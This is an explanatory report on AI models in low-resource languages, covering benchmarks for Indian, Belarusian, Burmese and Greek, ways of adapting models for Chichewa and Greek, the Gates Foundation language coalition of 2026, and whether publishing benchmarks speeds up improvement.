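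Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project have built a separate test with researchers at Microsoft. Bhat, Hamna and colleagues describe it in *Samiksha* as the first large community-driven evaluation of language models for India. It covers 11 languages. The organizers interviewed civil society groups about what people in fields like health and farming would ask a chatbot, and data workers then wrote queries based on their answers. This produced more than 25,000 queries and over 100,000 human evaluations, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*.

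Earlier public tests may still have influenced Anthropic. *MILU* (2024), a benchmark in 11 Indian languages, came out well before the data effort began. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, scored 72%, and models did worse in languages with less data and on subjects such as law and governance. Anthropic knew of the test by February 2026, because the system card it published with Claude Sonnet 4.6 includes MILU results. But the company hasn't said what prompted the data effort. It could have been a public score, an internal test, customer complaints, or the size of the market.

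The system card better supports a more modest claim, that developers do adopt public tests. In it, Anthropic says it is reporting the accuracy gap between English and some low-resource languages for the first time. Besides MILU, it used Global MMLU, which Singh and colleagues built. Anthropic's documentation also reports scores by language on the professional translations of MMLU that OpenAI released in 2024. OpenAI has accepted outside tests too. Volunteers added tests to its public Evals collection in 2023, including some in Belarusian, and the company later commissioned IndQA itself.

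A company can run a test, publish the result and change nothing about how it trains its models. Its tests may also leave out most languages. For the Sonnet 4.6 card, Anthropic ran its main tests of harmful and harmless requests in seven languages. Hindi is the only one from South Asia, and none is from sub-Saharan Africa.

### Finding the text

The next obstacle is that the text may not exist. Küpers found only one published collection of Oshiwambo sentences with English translations, containing about 5,500 sentences, all in Oshindonga. Meyabase, a Namibian translation project, reports a collection of about 70,000 pairs. Either is a useful start for a translation system, but neither is nearly enough to teach a chatbot to converse.

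Greek is at the other extreme. In *Krikri*, Roussis, Voukoutis and colleagues (2025) collected 91 billion tokens for their Greek model, 57 billion of them in Greek. The Greek text came from Wikipedia, government documents, academic repositories, literature and other open sources. Few low-resource languages have a state, universities and publishers that have produced that much text.

Chichewa, the most widely used local language of Malawi, falls in between, with a modest supply of text. For BYOL, a Microsoft project, Zamir and colleagues started with Chichewa web pages from a public collection. They then machine-translated English educational articles into Chichewa and included some of the articles in English so that the model would not lose its English. A language model rewrote all of this text to remove errors and harmful material. The final mixture had about 433 million tokens, in roughly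 equal parts.

To see how much each ingredient contributed, they trained the same small model, Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, on four versions of the mixture. The table gives the model's average score on a set of Chichewa tests for each version.

| Text used for further training | Average Chichewa score |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0 |
| Chichewa web pages as collected | 48.8 |
| The same pages, rewritten by a language model | 49.4 |
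| Rewritten pages plus English articles | 49.6 |
| Rewritten pages, English articles and machine-translated articles | 51.8 |

About three-quarters of the gain came from web pages that anyone could already download, so for Chichewa, at least, a shortage of data does not fully explain why the model was weak. Google had evidently not given the language much weight when it trained Gemma, and a small extra effort by another company was enough to improve the model. A published score could plausibly help in a case like this, because the text already exists and developers only have to use it.

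The machine-translated articles added about 2 points, but producing them requires good translation software. Zamir and colleagues compared five systems by translating English sentences into Chichewa and back, and chose Microsoft's Azure Translator. No such service exists for Oshiwambo, and the languages that most need extra text often lack the software to generate it.

For languages with almost no text, Zamir and colleagues rely on translation instead. Their example is Inuktitut, an Inuit language of Canada. They built a translation system from material such as news articles and children's books, using a language model to match sentences in the two languages. Translating questions and answers with this system raised accuracy by about 14% compared with asking the model in Inuktitut, but any translation errors carry over into the answers.

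### Training without losing something else

Outsiders can do this kind of training only on open-weight models, whose parameters they can download. If a benchmark shows that Claude or GPT-6.2 is bad at Chichewa, only Anthropic or OpenAI can fix it, and each has to weigh Chichewa against everything else the model does. Zamir and colleagues cite earlier research on the "curse of multilinguality", in which a model's overall performance declines as developers add languages. A local team that wants a model for one language faces a milder version of the same problem, because heavy training on new material tends to make a model lose some of what it learned earlier.

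Zamir and colleagues deal with this partly by merging models after training. They start with three versions of Gemma. One is the base model, which has only learned from raw text. The second is Google's chat version of it, and the third is their own version, which they trained further on the target language. All three have the same structure, so each parameter in one corresponds to a parameter in the others, and the team combines them one by one:

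merged = base + α × (chat − base) + β × (language version − base)

If a parameter is 0.50 in the base model, 0.54 in the chat version and 0.47 in the language version, and α and β are both 1, the merged value is 0.50 + 0.04 − 0.03 = 0.51. The merged model keeps much of Google's training in following instructions and behaving safely, and gains the new language without further training. Its English scores were about the same as Gemma's.

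Roussis and colleagues used a slower method to build KriKri, the Greek model that Kyriazi and colleagues later tested on school exams. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 110 billion tokens, including repeats of some of the more valuable material. This took about 50 days on 16 high-end graphics processors. They began with a larger share of English and gradually moved toward Greek, occasionally returning to English and computer code to help the model retain both.

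Roussis and colleagues also changed the tokenizer, which developers usually leave alone when they adapt a model. They added 20,992 Greek tokens to Llama's vocabulary, which reduced the average Greek word from 2.73 tokens to 1.65, while English stayed at 1.33. Each new token started with the average of the internal values of the pieces it replaced, and the team trained only the new tokens at first so that they would not disrupt the rest of the model. A team with enough text to train new tokens can therefore reduce the extra cost that speakers pay per word without waiting for a new generation of models.

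KriKri averaged 59.5% on six Greek tests, up from 48.7% for Llama, and 67.0% on six English tests, up slightly from 66.2%. But its chat version scored 25.7% on a difficult English successor to MMLU, compared with 31.1% for Llama's chat version, and was worse at mathematics. A company with mostly English-speaking customers might not accept those losses, even for a much larger gain in Greek.

Further training doesn't always help. *MILU* found that models adapted to particular Indian languages did only slightly better than random guessing, and that general multilingual models beat them. Qalb, the small Urdu model, had much the same problem on the exams that Tabassum and colleagues collected. The Greek and Chichewa projects suggest that choosing a good starting model and preparing the data carefully make the difference, though nobody has compared the projects under the same conditions.

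### Measuring the gain

The teams that train these models usually choose the tests too, and sometimes build them. In the Chichewa and Māori project, the team used machine translation to produce nine of the 12 tests for the finished chat models. Much of the training text was also machine-translated. A model could therefore gain points by getting used to the style of translation software, which is the kind of gain Schlangen warns about.

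The other three tests use human translations, and two of them are easy to compare with the average. The table shows percentage scores for Google's Gemma 3 chat models and for the model that Zamir and colleagues adapted from the 12-billion-parameter version.

| Test | Gemma 3, 12 billion | Adapted, 12 billion | Gemma 3, 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chichewa, general knowledge (human translation) | 55 | 66 | 63 |
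| Chichewa, reading (human translation) | 43 | 62 | 53 |
| Chichewa, average of all 12 tests | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| Māori, general knowledge (human translation) | 44 | 52 | 55 |
| Māori, reading (human translation) | 48 | 63 | 50 |
| Māori, average of all 12 tests | 43 | 52 | 46 |

The adapted model beats the original of the same size by 8 to 19 points on the human translations, so the gain doesn't come only from familiarity with machine-translated text. The claim that it also beats a model more than twice its size is less certain, because the larger Gemma was ahead on general knowledge in Māori, although its lead is within the margin of error on a test of 400 questions. Zamir and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare their model's answers with GPT-4o's, and found the two about equal. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the comparison relies on GPT-5's ability to judge Chichewa and Māori, so it is weak evidence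 of how the adapted model compares with today's leading chatbots.

KriKri has had a more demanding check. Five of the six original tests were translations from English, and Roussis and colleagues say that future evaluations should include more material written in Greek. The exception, a set of medical questions, showed the largest gain, from 33% to 54%. But the team had deliberately repeated medical texts during training, so that result may overstate KriKri's typical improvement.

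The Greek exam questions came later and had no connection with the original tests, although the two teams overlap. They are close to what Schlangen asks for, a second test that measures similar abilities in another way. On the multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, Kyriazi and colleagues found that KriKri beat Llama by 7 points on the university exams and 3 on the school exams, compared with 11 on the original tests. The gain on the written university questions was much larger, from 31% to 59%, but another language model graded the answers. The improvement in Greek seems to be real, but its size depends a good deal on the test.

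The same exams show how quickly a regional model can fall behind. Kyriazi and colleagues also tested Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, general models three to four times KriKri's size, which got 74% and 75% of the marks on the written university questions. KriKri builds on a 2024 model. A Greek team could start again with a newer one, but it would have to repeat most of the work, and the general models would meanwhile keep improving. KriKri still has advantages for an organization that needs a small model on its own machines, but someone who only wants the best answers in Greek would do better with one of the larger models.

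Public benchmarks also have to guard against developers who train towards the test to look good. Küpers will reserve 180 of the 600 Oshiwambo items for the official score and let anyone use the other 420 for training and experiments. But he will publish all 600, so the protection depends on developers keeping a promise not to look at the reserved items. He expects the published translations to end up in some model's training data eventually.

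The test also labels its items by 11 known difficulties, such as negation, honorific forms of address and agreement between nouns and verbs. A developer could write thousands of new Oshiwambo sentences that cover these difficulties. This would be training towards the test in one sense, but speakers would benefit if the model then got negation right in ordinary conversation. Training on the reserved sentences themselves would be much worse. To tell which had happened, someone would have to write new sentences with the same difficulties and see whether the score held up. The reserved set has only about nine items for each difficulty, too few to show whether a model has improved at any one of them.

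### The 2026 commitment on languages

In September 2026, the Gates Foundation brought together organizations that could cover most of the work, from collecting data to training and testing models. Its announcement, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026), lists 60 signatories, including Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Karya, AI Singapore, Lelapa AI, the World Bank and several government bodies also signed. They aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people who speak under-represented languages to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years.

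In the Gates Foundation's joint text, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the signatories treat the problem mainly as one of will and write that the barrier is no longer the technology. They call for open data that people have agreed to share, and for partners to "set benchmarks, and ensure model-makers use them". This goes further than most benchmark builders do, because it addresses the step at which a developer has to act, but they don't say what counts as use. A company could run a benchmark once before each release and publish the score, which wouldn't improve the model, or it could use the results to decide which languages get more training data, which would.

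The wording is also weaker where the text lists what the partners will do. The Gates Foundation and its partners promise to speed up work in four areas over the next year: open language data, "assessments and benchmarks that measure real gains against the global goal", usable tools, and safe ways of reaching people. The list does not require developers to use a benchmark. Each organization contributes its own resources and expertise, and the text sets no penalty for doing nothing. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have released many of the open-weight models that local teams build on, did not sign.

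The partners say they will report progress as they reach milestones, but they have not named the milestones, a date for the first report, or anyone outside the coalition who would check the results. They also have not published a list of the languages, a starting measurement, or a definition of being able to use AI in a language. Without that definition, it is unclear whether a chatbot that writes understandable but clumsy Chichewa would count as a success. The Gates Foundation said in its announcement that the coalition would work out its structure, governance and workstreams over the following year.

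Associated Press' *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets* (2026) reports that the coalition plans to reach its goal by coordinating existing efforts better. The week before, the foundation had committed $1 billion to AI projects in health, education and farming, but it has not said how much of that will go to languages. To explain why language matters to those projects, the foundation warned that when a pregnant woman in Malawi says her water has broken, a model could translate it as saying that she had "thrown away water". A multiple-choice test of general knowledge in Chichewa would not detect that mistake.

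The estimate of 3.4 billion people could also shape which languages get attention. The foundation doesn't explain how it arrived at the number, but it equals the total for the four lowest classes in the 2020 scheme by Joshi and colleagues. If that is the source, the goal includes about 1.1 billion speakers of 28 languages with a strong web presence, such as Indonesian and Cebuano. A coalition that measures progress by the number of people reached could get almost a third of the way there by improving models in those 28 languages, most of which already have the text that Oshiwambo lacks.

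## Has publishing benchmarks sped up improvement?

Language models have become much better at many low-resource languages since 2023, but there is much less evidence on whether publishing benchmarks helped cause the improvement. Scores should rise after a benchmark appears if publishing it helps, but they would also rise if developers were building better models anyway.

### M-GATE's trend across releases

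The broadest evidence of improvement comes from M-GATE's round-trip translation task, in which every language starts from the same English sentences. Burkert and colleagues plotted the scores of 53 models against their release dates, using each model's best configuration. The average score rose from 0.33 to 0.51 in the low-resource tier and from 0.82 to 0.85 in the high-resource tier, shrinking the gap from 0.49 to 0.34. The best recent models score about 0.74 in the low-resource languages.

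Part of the contrast arises because scores cannot exceed 1. High-resource scores had 0.18 left to gain, and newer models gained 0.03, or 17% of that. Low-resource scores had 0.67 left to gain, and newer models gained 0.18, or 27% of that. By this measure, low-resource languages still improved faster, but about one and a half times as fast rather than six times.

Each point on the chart is a different model, and the mix of developers changes from year to year. If the older releases included more small, cheap models, some of the rise would come from the mix. Few of the models date from before 2025, so the starting figure of 0.33 is the least certain part of the result. Reasoning modes also complicate the comparison, because newer models are more likely to have one, and turning one on raised translation scores in all 27 cases that Burkert and colleagues compared, by 0.05 on average. On the other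 hand, the score counts only M-GATE's 50 hardest sentences, which were chosen by testing recent models, and this probably makes progress look smaller than it was.

M-GATE's grammar scores can be tracked over time only within a single language. In Nepali, newer models tend to do better, though scores vary widely among models released at about the same time. The Nepali chart shows each model's best Nepali score across settings, which slightly exaggerates the trend.

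These problems make the size of the improvement uncertain, but newer models also scored higher than older ones on single-language tests in Belarusian and Burmese.

### Eight Belarusian tasks, two years later

When OpenAI invited volunteers to add tests to its Evals collection in 2023, it accepted only those that the models of the time did poorly on. Eight of the accepted tests were in Belarusian. By 2025 the questions and answers had been public for two years, and newer models might have been trained on them. Poritski and colleagues therefore wrote a second set of questions for each test, following the original author's procedure without reusing any items. They ran 11 recent models and GPT-3.5 Turbo, their reference point for 2023, on both sets. They ran almost every model at least twice and kept its best score on each test.

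The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The best recent model varies by task, so each of the last two columns includes scores from more than one model.

| Task | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new questions | Best recent model, old questions | Best recent model, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the syllables in a word | 66 | 96 | 98 |
| Write a spelled-out number in digits | 35 | 100 | 100 |
| Say whether a word exists | 54 | 84 | 81 |
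| Convert between official and classical spelling | 26 | 92 | 83 |
| Translate two English nouns so that they rhyme | 50 | 88 | 78 |
| Complete an analogy between word forms | 34 | 87 | 87 |
| Say whether a sentence is grammatical | 53 | 93 | 92 |
| Translate into Russian and back with no change | 12 | 86 | 88 |

The gains in grammar and word forms are the best evidence that models learned more Belarusian. Syllable counting and round-trip translation with Russian are much weaker evidence. A one-line program that counts vowels gets every syllable question right, and a program that copies its input gets full marks on the round trip, because only an identical sentence is marked correct. GPT-4.1 returned the original sentence only 4% of the time, although it usually kept the meaning. GPT-4o scored 7% on the new questions, below GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that doesn't mean it translates worse.

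Progress was slowest in judging whether a word exists. Half of the items are real words, so guessing gets 50%. Nine of the recent models scored between 53% and 61%, and only the two that reason before answering, OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-oss-120b, did much better. Most errors came from accepting non-words. All nine models accepted *masshtabny*, a common misspelling of *mashtabny* ("large-scale") that resembles the Russian word. Poritski and colleagues suggest that models have seen too little good Belarusian text, though they add that their prompt may have been vague.

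Converting official spelling into classical also stayed harder than the reverse. On the word-form task, models tended to choose a simpler pattern than the correct one. For "of the nightingale", they added an ending to *salavej* to get *salaveja*, but the Belarusian form is *salaŭja*. Even on the grammar task, where scores were high, all the models that don't reason before answering accepted a sentence that had "prosperity" in the wrong case.

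#### Old questions against new ones

If recent models had memorized the published answers, they would do well on the old questions and much worse on the new ones. Poritski and colleagues fitted a line through all the pairs of scores:

new score ≈ 1.01 × old score − 0.03

A line fitted to models' scores on the old and new questions predicts that a model that got 80% of the old questions right would get about 78% of the new ones right. The line accounts for 94% of the variation, and the researchers found no clear sign of contamination.

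Their results on each task support this. On average, the 11 recent models scored about 3 points lower on the new questions. Almost 90% of that loss came from spelling and rhyme, whose new questions are harder. The new spelling set includes words chosen to defeat a popular conversion program, and the new rhyme set allows more kinds of ending. On the other six tasks, the average loss was less than half a point. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 10 points on spelling, nearly as much as the recent models' average of 12.

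Contamination could still explain part of the loss in spelling and rhyme, where it would have the same effect on scores as harder questions. Poritski and colleagues lacked the resources for further checks, such as rewording the old questions to see whether scores fell. But memorized answers are unlikely to explain the large gains on the other tasks, since models made those gains on questions they could not have seen.

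A test can favour some models even when its questions are new to them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a Greek mathematics test with 250 problems translated by humans and the rest by a commercial language model. The base model scored 95.6% on the human translations, beating all three versions that the researchers had trained further. It scored 90.7% on the machine translations, where two of the three beat it. The further training had used text from the same commercial model family, so those versions were familiar with its style of Greek. They had not seen any of the machine-translated items, so a search for leaked questions would have found nothing. Rising scores on a machine-translated test may partly come from familiarity with the translator's style.

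OpenAI's preference for hard tests also makes improvement more likely, so the eight tasks probably improved more than a random sample of Belarusian tasks would have.

### Burmese across model generations

Burmese has more than 43 million speakers, but benchmarks for Southeast Asia have mostly left it out or relied on machine translation. In *BURMESE-SAN*, Aung, Montalan and colleagues (2026) worked with native speakers to build a set of 3,920 items covering seven tasks, including question answering, translation, summarizing and recognizing hate speech. They rescaled the results to 0–100, and the table gives the overall scores for five pairs of models.

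| Older model | Score | Newer model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.6 | GPT-5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 59.2 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.3 |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters) | 24.0 | Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 48.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 27.0 | Qwen 3 (32 billion) | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 23.1 | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 51.5 |

Aung and colleagues conclude that AI models' Burmese has improved rapidly and that the pace has recently picked up. Llama 4 Maverick is almost six times the size of Llama 3.3, so some of its gain may come from size. The Gemma and Qwen pairs are better evidence because the two models in each pair are the same size, and the newer one scored 18 to 24 points higher.

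The gains of the commercial models are less certain, partly because the overall score is not a simple average of the seven task scores. With a simple average, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 15 points to about 4, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over Gemini 2 Flash shrinks from 10 to about 6. The Gemma and Qwen models show large improvements by either method. The published results also probably contain an error, since Claude Opus 4.1 scores zero for question answering and 88 for translation.

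Improvement elsewhere has been slower. In *AfriSUD* (2026), a collection of grammatically labeled sentences in African languages, models had to identify each word's part of speech. GPT-4o averaged 72.3% without any solved examples and 78.6% with five. GPT-5.2 averaged 76.4% and 83.8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 80.2% and 86.7%.

### Why a rise proves little

M-GATE can't have caused the trend it records, because RWS published it in August 2026, after every model in the chart had been released. The same is true of the Burmese benchmark and of IndQA, on which GPT-5 outscored GPT-4o before OpenAI released the test. Most new benchmarks come with results for older and newer models, and those results show changes that happened before publication.

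Burkert and colleagues remark that progress has been fastest in the languages that existing benchmarks reveal least about. If so, models can improve quickly in a language that has no well-known benchmark. Benchmarks may still help, though. Models also started with the lowest scores in the languages with the fewest tests, so they had the most room to improve there, and might have improved even faster with better tests.

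A benchmark published years ago, like the Belarusian tasks, could in principle have influenced later models, but models also improved in other ways over the same years. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that scores on different benchmarks are highly correlated, even across unrelated subjects. One explanation is that a better model is better at nearly everything, Belarusian included. Another, which Epoch AI also raises, is that companies work on each subject separately so that every release improves in all of them. Published tests could contribute to the improvement in the second case but would matter little in the first.

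The Belarusian results include a clear example of a gain from general methods. On the new questions about whether a word exists, GPT-4.1 scored 60% and o4-mini scored 81%. OpenAI released the two models within days of each other in April 2025, so a new Belarusian test could not have influenced only one of them. The most obvious difference between them is that o4-mini reasons before it answers, which helps with many tasks in many languages. However, o4-mini did worse than GPT-4.1 at converting spelling.

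More training text would also raise scores, whatever prompted a developer to collect it. Commercial interest can lead a developer both to collect text and to create benchmarks, as in India, where Anthropic began collecting data before it announced any public evaluation. Governments can also produce text that raises scores. The European Union's translated laws may well explain why models handle Maltese better than its share of the web would predict.

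Languages with benchmarks also differ from those without. Building a test takes researchers who know the language, some money and usually a university. These conditions also lead to more digital text, more local models and more customers. Suppose Icelandic gets a benchmark, a language of similar size in Papua New Guinea doesn't, and models then improve faster in Icelandic. The benchmark might have helped, but Iceland's schools, publishers and technology companies would have given it an advantage anyway. The cause can even run the other way, if growing interest in a language leads someone to build the test.

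Some apparent progress comes from measurement alone. GlobalBench's global average, for example, can rise because someone adds a test. Song and colleagues hoped that its ranking of the most neglected languages would draw researchers to them and set off a feedback loop. Their chart of progress in finding names in text starts with English alone, then rises as they add results for African languages and a larger multilingual collection. Neither addition shows that the ranking led anyone to build a better system.

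A benchmark can influence a developer only if the developer knows about it and cares about the result. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, collected every benchmark that 11 leading developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63.2% were used by only one developer, and 38.5% appeared in a single release. The 15 most popular include the multilingual MMLU that OpenAI released, but mathematics dominates the list. Baack and colleagues left out system cards, where Anthropic reports its results in Indian languages, and no outsider can count the tests that companies run privately. Still, a new test in one small language competes for attention with hundreds of others.

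### The comparison that would test the claim

To estimate what a benchmark did, researchers need to know how models would have improved without it. They can't observe that, but they can use similar languages that didn't get a benchmark as a stand-in. Economists call this design difference-in-differences:

effect = (B after − B before) − (C after − C before)

B is the average score in languages that got a new benchmark, and C is the average in comparable languages that didn't. The first bracket is the gain in the benchmark languages from all causes, including general progress. The second is the gain that would have happened anyway, so subtracting it leaves the benchmark's effect.

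The numbers in the next table are invented. Suppose researchers published benchmarks for ten languages at the start of 2025 and none for ten similar languages. A separate test measures models from three years in all 20 languages.

| Languages | Models from 2022 | Models from 2024 | Models from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a new benchmark (B) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Without one (C) | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

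From 2024 to 2026, the benchmark languages gained 0.18 and the others gained 0.12, so the estimated effect of the benchmarks is the difference, 0.06. Without the comparison to the other languages, the estimate would have been 0.18, three times as large.

The result depends on the assumption that both groups would have gained equally if nobody had published anything. The 2022 scores partly support this, since the first group gained 0.10 and the second gained 0.09 between 2022 and 2024, before the benchmarks existed. If the first group had started at 0.25 instead, it would already have been gaining 0.06 more than the second every two years. The formula would then still give an effect of 0.06, even though the benchmarks had changed nothing.

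Researchers already use this design to study policies. *Ending the NIH embargo accelerated public access to funded research* (2026) examines what happened when the US National Institutes of Health stopped allowing a delay before research it funds becomes free to read. The study compares funded articles with other articles from the same journal and month, in 2025 and 2026. It averages the results, giving more weight to groups with more funded articles, and uses the change from 2024 to 2025 to check the earlier trend. It estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random samples of journals and recalculating the effect.

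A study of languages could follow the same steps, grouping languages with similar amounts of text, numbers of speakers and levels of digital support, then comparing those with and without a benchmark in each group. Close matching is essential because languages that start lower have more to gain. M-GATE's low-resource gain exceeds its high-resource gain by 0.15, but that difference is not the effect of anything that happened only to low-resource languages.

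#### Practical problems

The gain has to be measured with a test other than the new benchmark, because developers may train toward that benchmark. The test also has to exist both in languages that have a new benchmark and in languages that don't. Round-trip translation would suit this, since it needs no reference answers in the language. Researchers should test the same models in every language. A model that is stronger overall would then raise both groups' averages, and subtracting one average from the other would remove much of its advantage.

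Few languages have no benchmark at all. FLORES-200, a set of translated sentences, covers 200 languages, and two of the most widely used multilingual tests reuse its material. A study of benchmarks' effect would therefore have to compare languages that got something more, such as a native exam or a leaderboard, with those that had only FLORES-200.

A benchmark can also lead to improvement in languages it doesn't test. If a Filipino benchmark leads a developer to collect more text from all over Southeast Asia, models will improve in Javanese as well. The formula would then underestimate the benchmark's effect if Javanese were the comparison language. Choosing comparison languages from another region would reduce this problem, but such languages are usually less similar in other ways.

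Chance makes the effect hard to detect. Suppose each language has 100 questions, models get about half of them right, and each group contains ten languages. The margin of error is about 10 points for one language and about 3 for an average of ten. The formula combines four such averages, so its margin is about 6 points if their errors are independent. The invented effect of 0.06 would be barely distinguishable from zero. Asking the same questions each time would narrow the margin, but differences in how much languages improve for unrelated reasons would widen it.

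Researchers could also test the claim by comparing developers. Most of the benchmarks that Baack and colleagues counted appeared in only one developer's announcements, so researchers could check whether the developer that reports a language's test improves in that language faster than developers that don't. However, companies tend to publicize the tests they do well on, so researchers would need to know which tests a company had adopted before it saw the results.

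The strongest design would choose at random which languages get a published benchmark. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025), which applies difference-in-differences to the rise of new research topics, dismisses a randomized trial as impractical because nobody can force researchers to write about a given subject. Benchmark builders have more control. A team with tests ready in 20 languages could publish ten chosen at random and hold back the rest for two years, so that any other differences between the two groups would be due to chance. Speakers of the ten held-back languages would wait longer for a public score, however, and some communities might reasonably refuse.

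### The closest existing evidence

A limited search found no study that applies this design to benchmarks, for languages or otherwise. The search did not cover some narrower questions, such as whether languages in FLORES-200 improved faster than others or whether a new dataset leads to more papers on a language. Safaya and colleagues argue that a lack of benchmarks can hold back a language like Turkish. If so, AI competence in Turkish should have improved faster than in comparable languages after they published their benchmark in 2022. They could not test this in their paper because it came out at the same time as the benchmark.

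The lack of studies may be partly due to a lack of records. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) lists as an unanswered question how much benchmark progress reflects real improvement and how much comes from contaminated items. It proposes a shared "observatory" to track scores, question difficulty and contamination over time. A difference-in-differences study would need much the same data, particularly scores for older models, which companies eventually withdraw.

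The nearest thing to an estimate of how much benchmarks speed up improvement concerns search engines. In 1992, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which gives researchers shared collections of documents, questions and relevance judgments, and compares their systems every year. The first TREC collections had about 750,000 documents, while earlier collections had at most about 12,000. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, surveyed researchers about TREC's effects. On average, respondents estimated that web searchers could find what they needed 215% faster in 2009 than in 1999, and attributed 32% of the improvement to TREC.

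The figure is based on opinions about what would have happened without TREC. Nearly all of the 93 American respondents had used TREC's test collections, and about five in six had attended its workshops, so they knew the subject well but had reasons to think highly of the program. Rowe and colleagues warn that improvements are very difficult to attribute to any one factor, and they left the web-search figure out of their calculation of TREC's economic benefits. They also describe "215% faster" as taking about half the time, when it means less than a third, which suggests the figure is only a rough estimate.

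There is some firmer evidence that search systems improved. In 1997, Buckley, Singhal and Mitra tested each year's systems on the original 1992 TREC collection and found that most had improved significantly. Their own had improved by 20% to 25% a year. Easier tests can't explain the gains because the questions stayed the same, but there was no comparison group to separate the effect of TREC from that of faster computers or new ideas.

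Even if TREC caused a third of the improvement, a Tagalog leaderboard might do much less. TREC supplied data that most researchers could not have assembled themselves, and brought them together every year to discuss what had worked. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, told Rowe and colleagues that TREC had less influence on web search from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind the ones companies were using. Large AI developers today likewise have far more data than any public benchmark offers. A small university group working on Turkish or Tigrinya has more in common with the researchers TREC helped in 1992.

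Benchmarks may also steer research, whether or not they speed it up. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews work by Koch and Peterson, who partly blame a narrow focus on benchmark accuracy for the rapid decline of several other methods after deep learning took off around 2014. When publication depends on beating the best score, the safest choice is to refine a method that already works. Koch and Peterson's account is a historical interpretation with no comparison group. If it is right, a benchmark in a small language could draw effort to the language while pushing researchers toward large general models, which improve with more computing power, and away from methods that need less data.

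### Benchmarks followed by little gain

The Belarusian word test was in OpenAI's own public collection from 2023, so the company had easy access to it. Yet on the new questions GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 54%, GPT-4o scored 55% and GPT-4.1 scored 60%. With 300 questions, the margin of error on each score is nearly 6 points, so the gain over two years may have been close to zero. On the grammar questions, the same three models scored 53%, 71% and 85%. Both tests were in the same language and the same collection, so publication alone can't explain why the models improved much more on grammar. General progress in AI may have helped more with grammar than with words.

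TREC also reached a plateau. By 2004, its manager, Ellen Voorhees, acknowledged that top scores had shown little recent improvement on the traditional task of finding documents for a new question, according to Information Today. Weaker systems had caught up with the leaders. Voorhees attributed the stall at the top partly to researchers moving on to TREC's newer tasks. If so, the old benchmark remained available but became less useful as it lost researchers' attention, which could also happen to a language test that nobody updates.

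African languages have been part of FLORES-200 and the tests derived from it for several years, but they still have the lowest average score of any region on those tests, according to the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*. Including a language in a well-known benchmark has not been enough to close the gap, though scores from a single point in time can't show whether the gap would have been wider without FLORES-200.
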